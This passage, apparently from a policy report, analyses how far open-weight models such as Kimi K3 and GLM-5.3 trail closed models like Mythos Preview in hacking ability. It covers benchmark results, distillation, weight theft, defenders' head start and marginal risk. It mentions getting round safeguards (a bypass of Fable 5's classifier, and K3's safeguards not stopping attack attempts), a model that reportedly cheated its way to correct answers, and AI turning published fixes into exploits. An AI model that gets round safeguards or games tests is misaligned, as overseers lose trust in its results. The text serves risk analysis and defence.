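AISI found that the hacking gap, which was 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, had narrowed. Epoch AI's later figure doesn't show that the gap has widened again, because the two organisations use different tests.

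All these figures could be off in either direction. *How far behind are open models?* finds that public tests underestimate the gap by almost half compared with private tests, which developers can't train for. But private testers often use outside companies to host the open models, and faulty hosting can make those models look worse than they are. AISI thinks its results slightly underestimate open models because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

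A lag also doesn't measure cost. At advertised prices, one long run on AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could use the savings to make more attempts.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The model seemed at first to have nearly closed the gap with American models. Axios reported that it unsettled Silicon Valley by approaching American performance at a fraction of the cost, and its launch started the campaign for open weights that produced the industry letter.

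British and American government testers examined Kimi K3's hacking skills before its weights came out. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind the best closed models. In one test, ExploitBench, models try to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The best American models got as far as running their own code for 20 of the flaws on average, while K3 did so for none.

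The testers also used a simulated corporate network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps, or about 20 hours for a human expert. K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack once in ten attempts. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps in the same simulation. Opus 4.6 came out in early February, so K3 was about five months behind closed models on this test.

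K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for triggering alarms, so K3's one success shows only that it can take over a small, weakly defended network once someone has given it initial access.

K3 is also hard to run. Park (2026), in *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real*, gives its size as 2.8 trillion weights, which would take up 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits each. Few people have a computer that could hold it, though a criminal group could rent enough hardware. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models that fit on consumer graphics cards trailed the frontier by a year or less. An amateur who wants to work entirely in private may therefore have to wait longer than the headline lags suggest.

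### What distillation copies

Even without the weights, a developer can catch up faster through distillation, which means training its own model on a stronger model's answers. Amodei says distillation takes much less computing power than training from scratch and can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of American ones, but not level with them.

The new model learns what the stronger model's answers show, such as how to work through a programming problem. It learns much less about subjects where that model refused to answer or a classifier blocked the reply. A closed developer's safeguards therefore limit what rivals can copy as well as what users can do.

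Kimi K3 may be an example. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 to improve K3, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The article suggests distillation would explain why K3 does well on general tests but badly on hacking. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so Fable 5's answers would have taught K3 little about hacking.

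That explanation fits the results but doesn't prove the accusation. Moonshot may simply have put less effort into training K3 for hacking. It also had little time to copy Fable 5 on a large scale, because the June suspension meant the public had been able to use Fable for less than three weeks when K3 launched. Moonshot could still have used Fable's answers late in training, or answers from older Claude models, since Anthropic has linked thousands of fake accounts to the company. Kratsios also spoke for an administration that was considering sanctions against Chinese developers over distillation, according to Axios.

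Blocking answers doesn't stop a rival from developing the same skill independently. According to Anthropic, Z.ai gave up on extracting Fable 5's hacking abilities, but it also trained GLM-5.3 on practice hacking tasks. Regardless of what Z.ai copied, GLM-5.3 is much better at building attacks than K3.

### Theft and security levels

Stealing the weights could end the delay at once, at least for the thief, who would get the newest model instead of an imitation. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND proposed five security levels, based on which attackers a developer could probably stop.

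| Security level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable state hacking organisations |
| 5 | Those organisations' top-priority operations |

Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard seems closest to level 3, though it doesn't cover some insiders that level 3 does. Anthropic says no frontier developer has security that can withstand nation-state attackers, which would put levels 4 and 5 out of reach for now. If a state decides a model is worth a major operation, the model's developer probably can't count on withholding the weights to delay that state.

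There seems to have been no publicly confirmed theft of a leading closed model's weights in 2025 or 2026. This is only modestly reassuring, since a state that stole a model would have good reason to keep quiet and the developer might never notice. In the known incidents, outsiders used a model without copying it. For example, the contractors with the stolen access key gained access to Mythos Preview the same month Anthropic announced it was restricting the model to trusted defenders.

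### When open models caught up with Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview is a good test of these estimates because Anthropic restricted it to give defenders a head start. Anthropic's partners got access to it on 7 April 2026. Adding AISI's lag of 4 to 7 months gives a date between early August and early November 2026.

Some evidence suggested a longer wait. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. On the central estimate, closed models in general would have reached its level in November 2026, and open models would have followed between March and June 2027 if they trailed that trend by 4 to 7 months. AISI also warned that its estimate of the lag did not predict whether open models would repeat Mythos Preview's sudden improvement.

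In July, many people in the field still thought open models were far behind. Drew Dennison, co-founder of Semgrep, whose software checks code for flaws, said in SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* that GLM-5.2 had beaten Claude at detecting one common type of flaw. But he said Mythos stood out for turning flaws into working attacks, and that "nothing open-weight is close to that."

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 the next month. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), Anthropic announced that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". The evidence is more mixed. The ExploitBench figures below are Anthropic's own, as reported in Kumari's *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (2026). The GLM-5.3 result on multi-stage attacks comes from Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated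 its way to correct answers* (2026).

| Test | Mythos Preview | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, complete attacks | 56 of 410 attempts (13.7%) | 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%) |
| Irregular's simulated multi-stage attacks | 29.2% of attempts | 3 of 13 scenarios completed at least once |
| Epoch AI's index of hacking ability | About 7 months ahead of the trend | Level with the best closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier |

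On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 had nearly caught up with Mythos Preview after about four months, but it seems to be weaker at long attacks. It completed 3 of Irregular's 13 scenarios at least once, so its success rate per attempt was at most 23%. Mythos Preview's rate was 29.2%, assuming that Irregular used the same scenarios for both.

Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, also places GLM-5.3 behind Mythos Preview. A lag of six to seven months from August goes back to January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. By this measure, no open model had matched Mythos Preview by mid-October, six months after its launch.

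Memorized code may also make GLM-5.3 look more capable than it is. When Irregular asked it to find flaws planted in open-source code, the model drew on code it remembered from training in roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Irregular has seen closed models do this too. Memorization does not fully explain GLM-5.3's abilities, though, because Anthropic's researchers also used the model to find previously unknown flaws, including several in a browser that the model combined into a working attack.

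Attackers therefore had something close to Mythos Preview for building attacks, an important part of hacking, after four months, but had nothing that clearly matched it overall after six. AISI's range was about right for building attacks and may prove too short for the rest. Anthropic has an interest in stressing how dangerous an open competitor is, but Epoch AI and Irregular also rank GLM-5.3 as the best open hacking model they have tested.

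GLM-5.3 is also far easier to run than Kimi K3. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, it has 320 billion weights, about a ninth as many as K3.

### What defenders did with the head start

Anthropic gave defenders access to Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing. According to Zvi's *Claude Mythos #2*, the model went to a group of large launch partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations, and promised to report on progress after 90 days. It had already used the model to find thousands of unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

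Fasano and colleagues say the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Epoch AI used public records to count the serious flaws reported by 21 organisations. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said Mythos Preview and similar models had done the equivalent of a year's testing in less than three weeks.

Some of this would probably have happened without Mythos Preview. Epoch AI notes that Glasswing also paid for a lot of searching, and that older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one more minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools.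 Epoch AI concludes that its clearest advantages were in building attacks, judging which flaws were serious and raising fewer false alarms.

Finding a flaw protects users only after they install the fix, and publishing a fix can help attackers in the meantime. Mozilla, which develops Firefox and took part in Glasswing, publishes changes to the browser's code before the update reaches users, so an attacker can study a change and work out which flaw it repairs. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested whether GLM-5.3 could do this. It produced working attacks on six recent releases, for about $1,000 each. An attacker could have used them to read the files and saved passwords of someone who only visited a malicious page.

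The experiment shows how a head start can be partly wasted. Defenders with a restricted model may find thousands of flaws, but if fixes take weeks to reach users, attackers with a weaker open model can use the published fixes as a guide to the flaws. Software makers could reduce this problem by shipping updates sooner after publishing the code, which does not require the best AI model. Glasswing may still have been worthwhile, since an attacker with GLM-5.3 cannot exploit a flaw that users have already patched.

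### Marginal risk

If attackers can get the same help elsewhere, it matters less whether a particular developer withholds its weights. Marginal risk is a way to describe this:

marginal risk = risk when attackers can use the model − risk when they have everything else but not this model

"Everything else" includes open-weight models, jailbroken closed models, ordinary hacking tools and human experts. A model can be dangerous and still have a low marginal risk, because attackers would be almost as capable without it. Anthropic made a similar argument about Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 when it showed that eight weaker models could write the same attack code.

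Critics used a similar argument against Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes tests by AISLE, a company that uses AI to search for software flaws. AISLE gave eight models the code containing a flaw that Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos. All eight recognised the flaw, including a small open-weight model that costs $0.11 per million tokens.

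But AISLE gave the models the relevant piece of code, while Mythos Preview had to find it among all the other code. On another showcased flaw, the results varied widely, and one open model classified the faulty code as safe. The tests suggest that withholding Mythos Preview did little to keep attackers from recognising a flaw once they knew where to look. They are weaker evidence about searching a whole program or building a complete attack. Mythos Preview improved most at building complete attacks.

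Attackers can keep improving the software around an open-weight model they already have, so an estimate of its marginal risk made at release may be too low. Dennison told SC Media that in Semgrep's tests, results depended more on the software that directs a model to the right code than on the choice of model.

Another problem with judging each release separately is that small increases in risk compound. Suppose attackers cause 100 serious incidents a year and each new open model raises that number by 10%. Each developer can truthfully say that its model adds only a tenth to the existing risk, but after seven releases there would be about 195 incidents a year (100 × 1.1⁷). A low marginal risk is a good reason not to blame one developer for the total, but it does not make the total acceptable.

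### Abilities with no open equivalent

Supporters of withholding can reply that marginal risk is highest for the models that developers most want to protect. When Mythos Preview came out, no open model could build attacks nearly as well, so publishing its weights would have given attackers a capability they could not get elsewhere. The same is true of the best closed models now. By the time GLM-5.3 approached Mythos Preview's score on ExploitBench, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had surpassed Mythos Preview.

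This reply is right about the newest abilities, and a developer that keeps improving its models can renew the advantage. However, attackers don't always need the newest abilities. GLM-5.3 could attack recent versions of Firefox even though better closed models existed. An attacker only needs a model that can beat the target's defences, so a fixed six-month lag would give less protection each year if open models improved faster than those defences.

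The same delay is also more useful in some fields than in others. A software company can fix a flaw in days and send the update to millions of people, so it can do a lot of useful work in four months. Amodei expects defences against engineered viruses to take years. If an open model that could help make such a virus came out six months after a closed one, most of the work on those defences would still be unfinished, even with the closed model's weights withheld.

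The lag also depends on a few companies, mostly Chinese, choosing to publish their best models soon after training them. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for only two weeks. If it and its competitors began withholding the weights of their strongest hacking models, attackers without access to a closed service could have to wait much longer.
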